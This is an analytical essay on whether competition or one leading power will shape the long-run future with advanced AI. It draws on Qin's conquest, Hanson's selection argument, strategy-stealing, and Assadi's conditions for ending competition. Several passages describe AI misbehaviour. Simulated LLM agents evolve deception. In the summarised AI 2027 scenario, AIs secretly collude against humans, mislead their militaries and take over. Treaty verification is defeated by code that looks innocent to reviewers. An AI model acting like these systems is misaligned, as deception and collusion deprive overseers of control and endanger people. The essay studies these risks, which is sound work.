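In ancient China, a leading state did try to conquer its rivals, and it succeeded. During the Warring States period, seven major kingdoms fought and made alliances for more than two centuries. Between 230 and 221 BC, the western kingdom of Qin conquered the other six (Han, Zhao, Wei, Chu, Yan and Qi), and its king then took the title of First Emperor.

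From the 350s BC, the minister Shang Yang reorganised the kingdom of Qin for war. Qin registered its households, conscripted peasants, gave ranks and land to successful soldiers, and sent officials to govern districts directly instead of leaving them to hereditary nobles. Other kingdoms adopted similar reforms, in some cases earlier, but less thoroughly. Mountains also protected Qin, and its conquest of the fertile Sichuan basin in 316 BC gave it more grain and soldiers.

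Qin's rivals could have stopped it by working together, and they sometimes formed alliances to do so. But each kingdom wanted the others to bear the burden, and several were fighting one another for territory. Qin broke up the alliances with bribes and separate peace deals. After it destroyed a large army from Zhao in 260 BC, its remaining rivals had little chance of resisting it individually.

Conquest also made Qin stronger, because its officials could tax and conscript the conquered people. Atomic bombs would not have let the United States do the same in the Soviet Union. Qin's success therefore depended on an advantage in government as well as on the battlefield, and an AI lead that improved administration would be more like Qin's advantage than like the atomic monopoly.

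But Qin rule over a unified China lasted only about 14 years. The First Emperor died in 210 BC, and revolts broke out the next year against his successor's harsh rule. The last Qin ruler surrendered in 207 BC. The empire collapsed because of rebellions and struggles at court, not foreign conquest.

Whether the Qin dynasty's failure counts against lock-in depends on whether the dynasty or its form of government was supposed to last. The Han dynasty reunified China in 202 BC, kept much of Qin's system of government and ruled for most of the next four centuries. China later split and reunified several times, so a single empire kept returning even though no ruling house was permanent.

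### How often one state wins

Qin would be a poor guide if it were a rare exception, and balance-of-power theory suggests that it should be one. States threatened by a powerful rival can arm themselves, form alliances and copy the rival's methods. If they do this reliably, no state should be able to dominate the others for long.

Most of the evidence that state systems tend towards a balance of power comes from modern Europe. In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) tested the idea elsewhere, using case studies that cover more than 2,000 years and include Assyria, the Greek city-states, Rome, ancient India and China. In some cases power stayed balanced among several states, and in others one state became a hegemon, meaning that it dominated the rest. They concluded that the evidence contradicts any theory in which state systems tend towards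 balance.

A companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (edited by Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), contains eight case studies of balancing and its failures. One of them, *The Triumph of Domination in the Ancient Chinese System*, covers the Warring States.

A review of four books on the subject, summarised in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, also concludes that the evidence contradicts the stronger versions of the theory. A weaker version might hold, but only without the claim that states' efforts to balance produce a balanced system. States may try to balance against a rival and still fail, as Qin's neighbours did.

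These studies weaken the argument that competition will continue because rivals always unite against a leader. But they do not provide a precise base rate. The researchers chose cases to test a theory, so the share that ended in hegemony is not an estimate of how often leads succeed in general. That share also depends on whether a forecaster counts systems or years, since one long-lived empire can account for many centuries of hegemony but only one case.

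The base rate changes even more with the question. One state dominating a region is common, but no state has ever controlled the whole world, and no hegemony has been shown to be permanent. Forecasters who want a probability for something that has never happened sometimes use Laplace's rule of succession. If an event has happened *s* times in *n* comparable cases, the rule gives the next case a probability of

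(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

If a forecaster counts the eight case studies as eight failures to achieve permanent global control, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/10 chance that the next case succeeds. Counting only the atomic monopoly as comparable gives 1/3, and counting 98 regional powers would give 1/100. The rule starts by treating every possible frequency of success as equally likely, which gives a high starting probability to an outcome as extreme as permanent rule over the world, so none of these numbers is a reliable estimate. They mainly show how much the result depends on which cases the forecaster counts.

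Ancient empires are weak evidence about whether a power that could reach every country would come to rule the world. Assyria, for example, never ruled the world, but it could not have conquered Peru. Leads with global reach are more relevant, but there have been too few of them to show that they rarely end in world rule.

The historical record is reason to expect technological leads to erode, and to give regional hegemony a substantial chance when the leader can govern what it conquers. It also supports a low starting probability for permanent global control, though not a specific number. Unlike most earlier empires, a global hegemon would have no foreign rivals to bring it down. But the Qin dynasty fell to internal revolt, so a forecast of lock-in also has to explain how the winner would survive threats from its own subjects, officials and heirs.

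## Robin Hanson's forecast that selection will shape AI values

Robin Hanson expects selection to keep operating on AI systems and eventually to determine their values. Selection makes traits more common when they help their bearers survive, grow or copy themselves. The historical record covers only competition between humans, but Hanson bases his forecast on a process that would also apply to their successors, whatever they are made of.

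Hanson has applied the idea to several possible futures. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models a race to colonise space. The colonists at the front descend from whoever travelled fastest, so over time the front consists mostly of those who put nearly everything into speed. They may burn resources that slower colonists would have used for something else. *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy run by "ems", software emulations of human brains. Since anyone can copy an em quickly, the most productive ones soon outnumber the rest, and competition pushes wages down towards the cost of running an em.

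### From behaviour to values

Hanson extended the argument to values in *On Evolved Values* (2021). Evolution favours animals that act as if they wanted many descendants, but it gave humans a jumble of habits and desires that used to have the same effect, rather than a direct desire for descendants. Bostrom's example in *The Future of Human Evolution* is that a man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, and very few men do.

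Hanson thinks this mismatch is temporary, because a habit that works in one environment can fail in the next, while an agent that knows it wants descendants can work out how to have them wherever it is. So he predicts that after enough further evolution, our descendants will know explicitly that they value having more descendants. He calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows.

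The prediction does not depend on a free market. If a world government decided who could reproduce, selection would favour those who were good at influencing the government. If mobs punished anyone who broke their rules, selection would favour those who pleased the mob. In each case, the agents would do whatever was locally necessary to have more descendants.

The prediction also applies to generosity. Someone might build a bridge for strangers at the expense of their own family or community. If that leaves fewer people who share their inclinations, later generations will build fewer such bridges. Hanson asks whether civilisation is better off with more of these acts now and fewer later.

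Hanson thinks the only way to keep selection from shaping values is for a strong government covering the whole civilisation to stop evolution or slow it drastically. He rejects this because he fears that such a civilisation would slowly rot and might eventually meet aliens who had kept evolving. His argument describes what happens to values if selection continues, but it does not show that nobody will try to stop or slow it, or that the attempt would fail. A forecaster needs separate reasons to expect selection to continue.

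Hanson qualifies his conclusion by allowing that there may be many possible equilibria, including some in which the behaviour that produces the most descendants also serves other values. He doubts that such an equilibrium would last, but if several equilibria are possible, early choices could affect which one the world ends up in.

### Variation, inheritance and growth

Selection requires that individuals differ, that their successors resemble them, and that some kinds spread faster than others. Both genes and cultures meet these conditions. In *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution*, Vallinder gives the example of hunters who use arrows of different lengths. If others copy the most successful hunters, the best length spreads, even if each learner averages several hunters' arrow lengths instead of copying one exactly.

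Cultural selection can be powerful. Vallinder cites the sociologist Rodney Stark's estimate that the number of Christians grew from 1,000 in AD 40 to 34 million in AD 350, or about 40% a decade. Stark attributes some of this growth to Christian norms. Christians cared for one another during two plagues, so more of them survived, and their ban on killing infant girls helped them have more children.

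AI systems could easily meet the same conditions. Developers already make different systems for different purposes, base new versions on old ones, and copy what has worked for their competitors.

A small advantage is enough for one group to dominate if it lasts, as in the earlier example of firms that reinvest everything. If two groups of AI systems start out equal and one grows 1% more per generation, it will be about 21,000 times larger after 1,000 generations (1.01^1000). Even if the slower group starts out a million times larger, the faster one catches up after about 1,400 generations.

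The size of the advantage matters much more. If it is 0.01% instead of 1%, the ratio after 1,000 generations is only 1.1 to 1.

A thousand human generations take more than 20,000 years, but AI systems could pass through a thousand versions in less than three years if a new one appeared every day. Selection might work more slowly than this calculation suggests, because a company can update its software much faster than it can acquire chips, factories or customers. A new version each day need not bring another 1% of extra growth each day.

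A more general description of selection is the Price equation, which applies to genes, companies and software alike. Let *z* be how much of a trait an agent has, *w* the number of successors it leaves, and *d* the average difference between its successors' trait and its own. If *W* is the average of *w*, then

change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*W* + E(*wd*)/*W*.

The first term measures selection. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive if agents with more of the trait tend to leave more successors. The second term measures how the trait changes between agents and their successors, and E stands for the average. In the example, *z* is 1 in the faster group and 0 in the slower one. The covariance is then 0.0025, *W* is 1.005 and the second term is zero, so the faster group's share rises from 50% to about 50.25% in one generation.

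Hanson's forecast could therefore fail in two ways. Values might have no effect on growth, which would make the covariance zero. Or successors might keep changing for unrelated reasons, so that the second term outweighs the first.

Unrelated changes can matter even when they are rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the faster group's successors loses the trait that makes it faster, and none of the slower group's successors gains it. The faster type then settles at about 90% of the population instead of taking over. If more than about 1 in 100 lose the trait each generation, the 1% advantage cannot make up for the losses, and the faster type's share shrinks towards zero.

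Random copying errors are unlikely to be common in AI. Bostrom notes that error-correcting codes could make them negligible, and that a digital mind could verify a copy before running it. But he thinks new values could still emerge when agents learn, upgrade themselves or combine parts of different minds. Preventing all such changes might require a completely static society, and prevention would come too late if the original population already included agents who wanted to multiply at any cost.

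### Copying the winning strategy

The main objection to Hanson's forecast is that an agent does not need to value growth to grow. Suppose one AI wants as many copies of itself as possible, while another wants to fill the world with museums. The second will fall behind if it starts building museums immediately, but it could foresee this, reinvest everything as its rival does, and build the museums after the race. Both would then grow at the same rate, so the covariance between values and growth would be zero and selection would not change their shares.

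The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, applies this idea to competition between humans and unaligned AI, which does not share the goals of the people it is supposed to serve. He assumes that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could use an analogous one to gain a similar amount of "flexible influence", meaning influence they can later use for any purpose. Christiano states the assumption so that other arguments can rely on it, and he discusses several ways it could fail.

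In a race to colonise space, having goals besides expansion could put a self-replicating probe at only a tiny disadvantage. The probe would already have to carry an AI system, maps of the sky and plans for building more probes, so instructions to build something worthwhile later would add almost nothing to its mass. If they slowed it by one part in a trillion, it would be only 0.01 light years behind a rival without them after a journey of 10 billion light years. Chance differences, such as the distance to the next star, would matter far more.

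Even this handicap would decide the outcome of an endless race, because the faster probes would eventually surround the slower ones and take nearly everything beyond them. But the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so the race can cover only some billions of light years. Once nothing is left to claim, a patient civilisation can spend what it has on its real goals.

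This strategy works only if spending eventually becomes safe, either because competition ends or because property is secure enough that an owner can spend some of it without losing the rest. If competition never let up, the AI that wanted museums would have to keep postponing them, and it would behave exactly like the rival that wanted copies of itself. Its values would survive but have no effect on the world. Strategy-stealing therefore answers the claim that selection will change values, but it offers little comfort to anyone who expects intense competition forever.

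Bostrom doubts that saving now and spending later would work without a central authority. Powerful rivals might rob the savers or get governments to pass laws against them, and nobody yet owns most of the resources in space. The savers' values might also change while they wait. If millions of people want to preserve a valuable way of life, each may leave the others to pay for it.

In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai argues that people may not understand a superior AI's subtle strategy well enough to copy it. An AI that defers to its user's mistaken wishes would also do worse than one that plans far ahead for its own purposes. Christiano replies that the user can give the AI a broad instruction, such as to acquire influence and keep it under the user's control, and leave the details to the AI. But he worries that some people will hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it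 seems like a good idea at the time.

### The cost of checking successors

Even an agent that plans perfectly must ensure that its successors will carry out the plan. The AI that wants museums must check that each new version still wants them, and it may have to reject a much more capable design because it cannot tell what that design would do. An agent that is happy with any powerful successor can adopt the design immediately and send out copies of itself without worrying that they will turn against its original goals.

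If checking that successors share an agent's values takes a lot of resources, agents that skip the checks grow faster and become more common. Values then affect growth, because some are harder to pass on safely than others. This restores part of Hanson's forecast, since agents that want powerful successors of any kind gain the most.

Britain's American colonies are a rough parallel. Britain lost control of them, but they spread its language and much of its law further than it could have done alone. It would have had less influence if it had refused to found any colony it might lose.

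But extreme carelessness is a disadvantage, because an agent whose successors are nothing like it has no lasting influence, however powerful they become. Selection should therefore favour some intermediate level of care. That level is probably lower when there are new territories or technologies to exploit, because moving quickly then brings the greatest rewards.

How much this matters depends on whether checking slows careful agents in every generation or uses up resources only once. If it makes careful agents grow 1% less in every generation, careless ones will outnumber them by 21,000 to 1 after 1,000 generations. If careful agents can instead solve the problem once, using 10% of their resources, and then grow as fast as everyone else, their share falls from 50% to about 47% and stays there.

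The argument also tends to overlook that careless agents do not check their successors, so they cannot be sure those successors will be careless too. By the earlier calculation, a 1% growth advantage disappears if more than about 1 in 100 of their successors become careful each generation and no successors of careful agents become careless. Carelessness can spread only if it is inherited fairly reliably, perhaps because becoming careful is difficult.

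Selection might also produce the patient agents that strategy-stealing requires. Vallinder discusses Hanson's 2018 claim that those who care explicitly about the distant future will eventually dominate it. Planning horizons have grown from the length of a chase for predators to a year for farmers and several years for modern organisations. As longer plans become feasible, Hanson expects people who make them to gain influence over people who don't.

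Vallinder points out that these are very few examples to extrapolate from. It is also uncertain whether caring about the distant future gives much of an advantage, although more patient countries tend to have higher incomes. If Hanson is right about patience, selection could determine how far ahead agents plan without determining their goals. That would be much less disturbing than the outcome he predicted in 2021.

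The disagreement therefore comes down to several facts about future AI systems:

| | Selection keeps changing values if | Existing values can last if |
|---|---|---|
| Copying strategies | Agents with some goals cannot find or follow the winning strategy | Agents with almost any goal can |
| Checking successors | Each new design needs expensive new checks | One method works for many generations of designs |
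| Spending | Agents that spend on their goals keep losing ground | The race ends, or property becomes secure |
| New values | Learning and redesign keep producing them | Agents can detect and reverse unwanted changes |

Developers cannot yet reliably check what an AI system values, but this is only weak evidence for Hanson's forecast. Much more capable systems may be better at examining their successors, but those successors may also be harder to examine, and the present difficulty doesn't show which effect will be larger.

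### What selection could remove

Competition could continue indefinitely and still lead to a bad outcome. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* describes two ways this could happen, both starting from a world where people can upload their minds to computers.

In one scenario, uploaded people start hiring modules to do their mental work instead of using their own abilities, first for arithmetic, then for language, and finally for making decisions. Uploads that insist on doing everything themselves are less efficient, and rivals gradually replace them. The result could be a rich and highly complex society in which nobody is conscious. In the other scenario, the workers remain conscious, but those who spend time on humour, friendship or art lose out to those who work without stopping.

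Bostrom offers these scenarios as possibilities, to cast doubt on the assumption that evolution will keep producing things we value because it has so far. Any species able to ask whether evolution tends to produce such things must come from a planet where it produced intelligent life, even if it failed to do so on nearly every other planet. Our history is therefore weak evidence that the good trend was likely.

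Art and play may have survived so far partly because they display qualities that are hard to fake, as a peacock's tail does. Bostrom doubts that this would protect them among digital minds, which might not reproduce sexually. An auditor could also inspect a digital mind's abilities directly, so it would have less need to signal them.

The outcome could be a disaster even if those who enjoy life survived. They might keep everything they had while others took all the new resources, so their share of the world would shrink towards nothing. Bostrom concludes that if evolution is heading this way, only a singleton could change its course, for example by taxing outsourced minds and subsidising conscious ones. A single country with such a policy would fall behind countries without it.

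Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, expects selection to make AI systems selfish much sooner. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), "selfish" describes behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends that result. One company might tell its AI never to break the law, while another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options, so it will tend to do better, and other companies will copy it. As companies hand AI more decisions to stay competitive, people will have less influence over which systems spread.

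This argument is convincing where selfish behaviour is advantageous and nobody can detect or punish it. But selection favours whatever spreads best in a given environment. While people decide which AI systems to buy, copy or shut down, it may favour systems that people find useful and trustworthy, as well as systems that merely seem trustworthy. Hendrycks's conclusion therefore depends heavily on his prediction that people will lose control over which systems spread.

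The paper *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how that loss of control could happen even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, told Rob Wiblin in an August 2025 interview that he thinks Western states have treated their citizens well for the last two or three centuries because they needed people to work and fight. Once machines can do both more cheaply, a state that supports its citizens and lets them protest will be at a disadvantage against one that does not.

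Wiblin asked why people would not just become rich, since they might still own the machines. Duvenaud compared them to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, which had land and political connections but missed out on most of the new wealth. He expects life to be comfortable at first, but sees danger later, when the machine economy has grown so large that land or energy becomes scarce and keeping a few people on an acre of ground looks like a criminal waste. He says evolutionary pressure selects by default for "locust-like beings" that want growth for its own sake.

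Duvenaud gives a 70–80% chance that humanity will lose much of what it values by 2100, but he admits he has no conclusive argument against humans keeping a small share of the economy forever. If the economy became thousands of times larger, a small share could support everyone in luxury. In the future he considers most likely, gradual competition goes on for a while but is cut short when an AI system escapes control or somebody takes over quickly. Someone can therefore accept most of his account of competition and still expect it to end.

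### Experiments with AI agents

Researchers have begun to test selection on agents built from large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) comes closest to the process Hanson and Hendrycks describe. Twenty agents sell answers to arithmetic problems, each starting with a slightly altered copy of the same instructions. When an agent goes bankrupt, a new one replaces it, with instructions copied from one of the five most profitable agents and then altered.

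One version of the market rewards accuracy, and another rewards agents for using few tokens, the pieces of text that an LLM processes. In a control condition, the experimenters choose the parent at random from the whole population, which shows how much the instructions change without selection. The agents developed undesirable traits that the market did not directly reward. These traits spread because they occurred alongside traits that it did reward, an effect the researchers had designed the experiment to demonstrate. Somebody who sets up a market for AI systems may therefore also select for traits they did not intend.

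*Evolving Deception* (2026) reports a more worrying result from tests of six LLM agents in 50 scenarios, in which the agents competed repeatedly and revised their own behaviour. When nothing constrained these revisions, the agents drifted towards deception, even where honest strategies could also succeed. The researchers attribute this to deceptive strategies carrying over better between tasks. The agents also learned to rationalise their deception.

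But *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) found almost the opposite in a simulated hunter-gatherer society. The agents had different moral dispositions, and the researchers ran the simulation 20 times across four settings. Agents who helped everyone, or who helped those who helped them, survived most consistently. Selfish agents did badly, partly because of how they treated one another.

These results are compatible because the simulations reward different behavior. Selfishness is risky for hunter-gatherers who need one another's help, while a deceptive seller may never meet the same customer again. Supporting Hendrycks's forecast therefore requires evidence that real markets for AI will resemble the environments that reward deception. Simulations alone cannot provide that evidence, because experimenters can build either kind of environment.

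Another difficulty is that LLMs learn from human writing before any experiment begins. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), agents completely stopped attacking one another when they had to compete for mates instead of survival. The researchers had not told the agents how to behave, and they attribute the result to human strategic knowledge in the training data, which they compare to genetic memory.

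The agents in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) may also have been acting as characters in a survival story would. They reproduced without being told to, and their population grew exponentially over 200 steps in a world with plenty of food. The researchers suggest that the agents have intrinsic reproductive drives. This looks like the desire for descendants that Hanson predicts, but he expects it to result from long selection, and these agents showed it from the start.

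Selection can also leave a population varied. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated 512 users who each chose an LLM and a general attitude for it to adopt. Less successful users tended to imitate more successful ones, and each choice had a 0.25% chance of changing at random. Over 2,000 generations, the population fluctuated around a typical mix rather than settling on a single combination, because random changes kept reintroducing the alternatives.

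A direct test of strategy-stealing would give agents different final goals, let them design their own successors, and require them to use some of their resources to check those successors' goals. If agents with unusual goals kept their share of resources through many redesigns, Hanson's forecast would look much weaker. If their share shrank whenever checking took more resources, that would be evidence that competition can keep changing values even among agents that plan ahead.

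## Guive Assadi's three conditions for ending competition

Hanson thinks that only a strong government covering the whole civilisation could keep selection from shaping values. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (2023), Guive Assadi, then a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggests two other possibilities. Independent powers might coordinate well enough to restrain competition without a common government, or defence might become so easy that each power could ignore its rivals. Assadi uses these three conditions to set a minimum probability that competition will shape the long-run future.

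### Futures that nobody chose

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Only the preferences of those who held power before the competition started count. Their successors may be happy with the result, but only because competition changed what they want. A compromise between the original powers counts as a chosen future, even if none of them gets everything it wanted.

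Assadi's main example is the spread of farming. Farming feeds more people on the same land than hunting and gathering does, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win when they fought foragers for territory. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or took up farming. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than foragers. Assadi concludes that most people would probably have rejected the change if they could have chosen, although nobody from the time left a record of what they wanted.

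Modern societies seem to have more freedom to make costly choices. Many countries, for example, restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although Assadi thinks this puts them at an economic disadvantage. He suspects that this freedom depends on economies growing faster than populations. If growth eventually reaches physical limits while populations keep rising, incomes could fall back to subsistence, and societies that made costly choices would again lose out to competitors. In *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, a 2023 Hear This Idea interview, he says it is debatable whether populations will keep rising, but notes that digital minds would be very easy to copy.

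### Trends towards a world government

Assadi extends Bostrom's trend towards larger political units back into biology, where single cells came first, then organisms with many cells, and then animals that live in groups. But he notes that the same history supports the opposite forecast, because neither politics nor biology has ever produced a single unit, except perhaps when life began.

A world government could form voluntarily if international bodies gained the power to use force. They now rely on weaker incentives. The International Atomic Energy Agency can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from a country it believes is building a bomb, but it cannot send troops. Assadi's precedent is the United States, which replaced its loose Articles of Confederation with a federal constitution in 1789. But the American states were much more alike than today's great powers, and it took a civil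 war to settle whether they could leave.

Hanson has suggested that national elites are merging into a global one, which might gradually become a kind of world government. He cites the similarity of regulations across countries as evidence. Assadi told Hear This Idea that he has become less convinced of this, because elites were also closely connected in medieval Europe and before the First World War, and those connections did not prevent war in 1914.

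Existing institutions may also be a poor guide to whether a world government will form. In AD 600, someone asking whether one state would soon control the Middle East and North Africa would have compared the Byzantine and Persian empires and missed the rise of Islam. A world government could also come from conquest, if one country's technology or economic growth left the others far behind.

### The lower bound

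Assadi's minimum probability comes from multiplying the chances that each condition fails:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination | no world government) × P(no strong defence | no world government or strong coordination).

The vertical bar means "given". Assadi does not provide numbers, so those below are only illustrations.

| No world government | No strong coordination | No strong defence | Lower bound |
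|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 34% |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 73% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8% |

Being 90% sure that one condition holds lowers the bound from 34% to 5%. Giving each condition an 80% chance of holding if the others fail lowers it further, even though the forecaster is less sure of each one.

The chances have to be conditional because the conditions affect one another. Powers that distrust each other too much to form a world government will probably also struggle to coordinate. But strong defence makes conquest harder, so the absence of a world government is some evidence that defence is strong. Suppose defence has a 30% chance of being strong, and a world government has a 10% chance of forming if defence is strong and a 40% chance if it is weak. Learning that no world government formed then lowers the chance of weak defence from 70% to about 61%.

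Assadi also allows for the chance that humanity goes extinct or loses control to AI before any of this happens. If that chance is 20%, the bound of 34% falls to 27%.

Because the formula gives a minimum, a bound of 5% means that people have at most a 95% chance of choosing their future. The chance may be lower, because a world government could exist without restraining competition.

The bound also differs from the probability of persistent competition, which is closer to the chance that no world government ever forms (70% in the first example). An evolutionary future could end in a singleton if rivals competed until their values had changed completely and one of them then took over the world. Conversely, strong defence could prevent an evolutionary future while leaving many rivals in place.

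### Whether competition decides everything else

The bound is valid only if competition decides the future whenever all three conditions fail. Assadi says he does not see how an evolutionary future could be avoided in that case, but there are several reasons to doubt that it is inevitable.

Random drift might matter more than competition. Ben Garfinkel, who supervised Assadi's research, argues in an Effective Altruism Forum post that no generation gets to choose the future while there is strong competition or substantial drift. A future produced by drift would be unchosen but not evolutionary in Assadi's sense. Garfinkel thinks technology and economics have mattered more than drift so far, though drift could become more important if selection weakens. He guesses that without technological and economic change, the average society of AD 1000 would have differed less than half as much from that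 of 10,000 BC.

Competition may also leave many things undecided. Garfinkel notes that Europe has been mostly Christian and the Middle East mostly Muslim for more than a thousand years. These regions competed throughout, but neither religion gave its followers enough of an advantage to replace the other. If many values are about equally competitive, early choices among them could last even if none of Assadi's conditions is met.

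In strategy-stealing, agents compete now and pursue their own goals later. Assadi argues that Carl Shulman's version, which concerns space settlers, fits his rule rather than being another exception, because it relies on a strong defensive advantage eventually arriving.

The rule would be true by definition if "strong defence" meant that people can safely ignore their rivals. But estimating the chance of strong defence would then require both a forecast of military technology and knowledge of how much each choice people might want to make would put them at a competitive disadvantage. Assadi's premise is most convincing for choices that greatly affect growth or military power, and much less convincing for other choices.

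### How long the conditions must last

Assadi points out that a world government that ruled for a million years and then broke up would still leave most of the future to competition, since Earth could stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years. The conditions are less likely to hold if they also have to last. If each has a 30% chance of arising and, once it arises, a one in three chance of lasting long enough, then each has a 90% chance of failing, and the bound rises from 34% to 73%.

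But no single condition has to last forever if another replaces it in time. A world government could divide up space, protect each colony's property while it was weak, and dissolve once the colonies could defend themselves.

A government might also use a short period of security to obtain a longer one. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill imagines leaders who can secure their power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If they have a 90% chance of surviving each period, they have about a 17% chance of surviving 17 periods, or 1.3 million years. Their chance would be far lower if the yearly risk stayed constant, but here it falls by about half with each period. MacAskill's example does not show that real leaders could achieve this.

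Timing also matters, because a world government that forms after competition has changed everyone's values will preserve the changed values. The conditions also have to cover everyone within reach. Assadi credits Lukas Finnveden with observing that the problem would return each time civilisations from different planets met.

### Why rivals fail to make deals

Groups can sometimes restrain competition without a government. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, prevented overfishing by limiting licences and dividing the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for their starting positions, then moved over one spot every day. Anyone who cheated would be in somebody else's spot, so the fishers could enforce the rules themselves. Countries have also agreed to restrict chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

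States with AI might find this much harder. A fisher who cheats gets a few extra fish, and the neighbours can respond the next day. A state that secretly breaks an agreement on AI might become too powerful for anyone to punish.

Assadi bases much of his analysis on the political scientist James Fearon, who asked why rational states ever fight. War destroys things that both sides value, so some peaceful deal should be better for both. Suppose two powers dispute resources worth 100, and each would suffer losses worth 10 in a war. If both believe the stronger power has a 60% chance of winning everything, it expects to gain 50 from war and its rival expects 30. Both would be better off with any split that gives the stronger power between 50 and 70.

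Private information can make such a deal impossible. If the stronger power has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning to 80%, it will want at least 70. But if its rival thinks that chance is only 50%, the rival will want at least 40, and the two demands add up to 110. Revealing the weapon might make a deal possible, but it could also help the rival defend against it. Similarly, a state might be unable to prove how capable its AI is without revealing how to build it.

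Technology could help here. For example, zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else, might eventually let a state prove that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack without giving away where its weapons are. But Assadi warns that technology could also make deception easier, and he thinks it is too early to be confident which effect will be larger.

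Even with perfect information, the two sides may be unable to commit to a deal. A power that receives 60% of the disputed resources may use them to become stronger and then demand the rest, so its rival might prefer to fight immediately, while it still has a chance. Rapid progress in AI could make this worse by changing the balance of power soon after they sign.

One remedy is for both sides to deposit money that they would lose if they broke the agreement. After the Iranian revolution, the United States and Iran used frozen Iranian assets to settle claims against each other, and Assadi believes they resolved more than 90% of those claims. But a deposit is unlikely to deter a state that expects to gain permanent control of the world by cheating.

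### Treaties that AI enforces

MacAskill proposes a stronger commitment, in which two countries train an AGI that understands a treaty and has the goal of enforcing it. All of their military and police AIs and robots would also have to obey the treaty, so neither government could order them to break it. The countries could keep copies of the original AGI and use them to check that later versions still had the same goals. MacAskill thinks both sides would probably want some treaties like this, though not necessarily permanent ones, to avoid the waste of war and economic conflict.

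Such a treaty requires each country to verify what the other's AIs will do, including any hidden AIs. The Underhanded C Contest shows how difficult this could be even with ordinary software. Entrants write programs that misbehave but look innocent to expert reviewers. In 2015, the task was to write software that helps inspectors confirm that an object is a nuclear weapon without learning its design. The winning program changed how much of the data it analysed, so an object with a tiny amount of nuclear material could pass as a weapon. A country could have used it to keep weapons that it claimed to have dismantled.

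Programming languages that allow mathematical proofs about a program's behaviour might prevent this trick, although people could still misunderstand what the proof guarantees. Neural networks, which most current AI systems use, are much harder to inspect because their behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. MacAskill's proposal therefore depends on major advances in interpretability, the study of how these numbers produce that behaviour.

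*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, describes a treaty between rival AIs. In one of its two endings, the leading American AI (Agent-5) and its Chinese counterpart (DeepCent-2) both have goals their developers did not intend. They secretly agree to support each other against humans, while each convinces its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons.

By 2029 the United States and China are both heavily armed, and their AIs propose replacing themselves with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to help both countries flourish. The countries install it under international monitoring on all the chips that ran the old systems. But Consensus-1 serves the AIs that designed it, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

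This treaty ends the competition between the AIs. But it fails the humans, because they can check which system is running but not its goals, and they rely on the old AIs to design the new system. To avoid this, the countries would need inspectors who understood the new system well and had not secretly sided with its designers.

The scenario is fiction, so it is not evidence that such a deal is likely. It also assumes that advanced AIs can coordinate very well. People who expect such coordination often argue that AIs could show each other their code and rewrite themselves so that they would keep a promise. Assadi is not convinced, because an AI built from neural networks might understand its own workings as poorly as we understand our brains. *AI 2027* avoids this difficulty by having Agent-5's predecessor rewrite much of itself as readable code.

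A deal might be harder to reach with more parties. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up to the scenario, has three leading American companies instead of one, with the two challengers only a month behind. An AI left out of a secret agreement could have good reason to expose it.

If the parties succeeded, the result might be hard to distinguish from a world government. A reader's comment on the LessWrong version of *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* describes Consensus-1 enforcing a treaty and ownership rights with a robotic police force. If nobody could resist that force, Consensus-1 would be a singleton, even if the countries kept their flags and parliaments. Assadi acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy and says it is unclear whether the United States under the Articles of Confederation was one state or several.

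### Defence between the stars

Strong defence would make agreements less necessary. For thousands of years, until ships improved, the sea protected foragers on the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean from the farmers who were displacing foragers elsewhere. The islanders did not have to defeat the farmers or negotiate with them, because the farmers could not reach them.

Distances in space are much greater and might help the first owners of star systems keep them, as in MacAskill's example. Settlement could begin soon after advanced AI arrives. He estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. The craft could carry an AGI and tiny robots to build an industrial base on arrival.

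If the first owners could keep their systems or trade them, much would depend on how the systems were first divided. A rule of "finders keepers" would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, while an auction would favour whoever was richest.

Defence may be easier than attack for some physical reasons. A defender might see an attack coming from very far away and would have the energy and materials of a whole star system, while an attacker would have to bring everything across interstellar space. The expansion of the universe will eventually cut groups of galaxies off from one another, but Assadi puts this tens of billions of years away, and it would not protect rivals within the same group.

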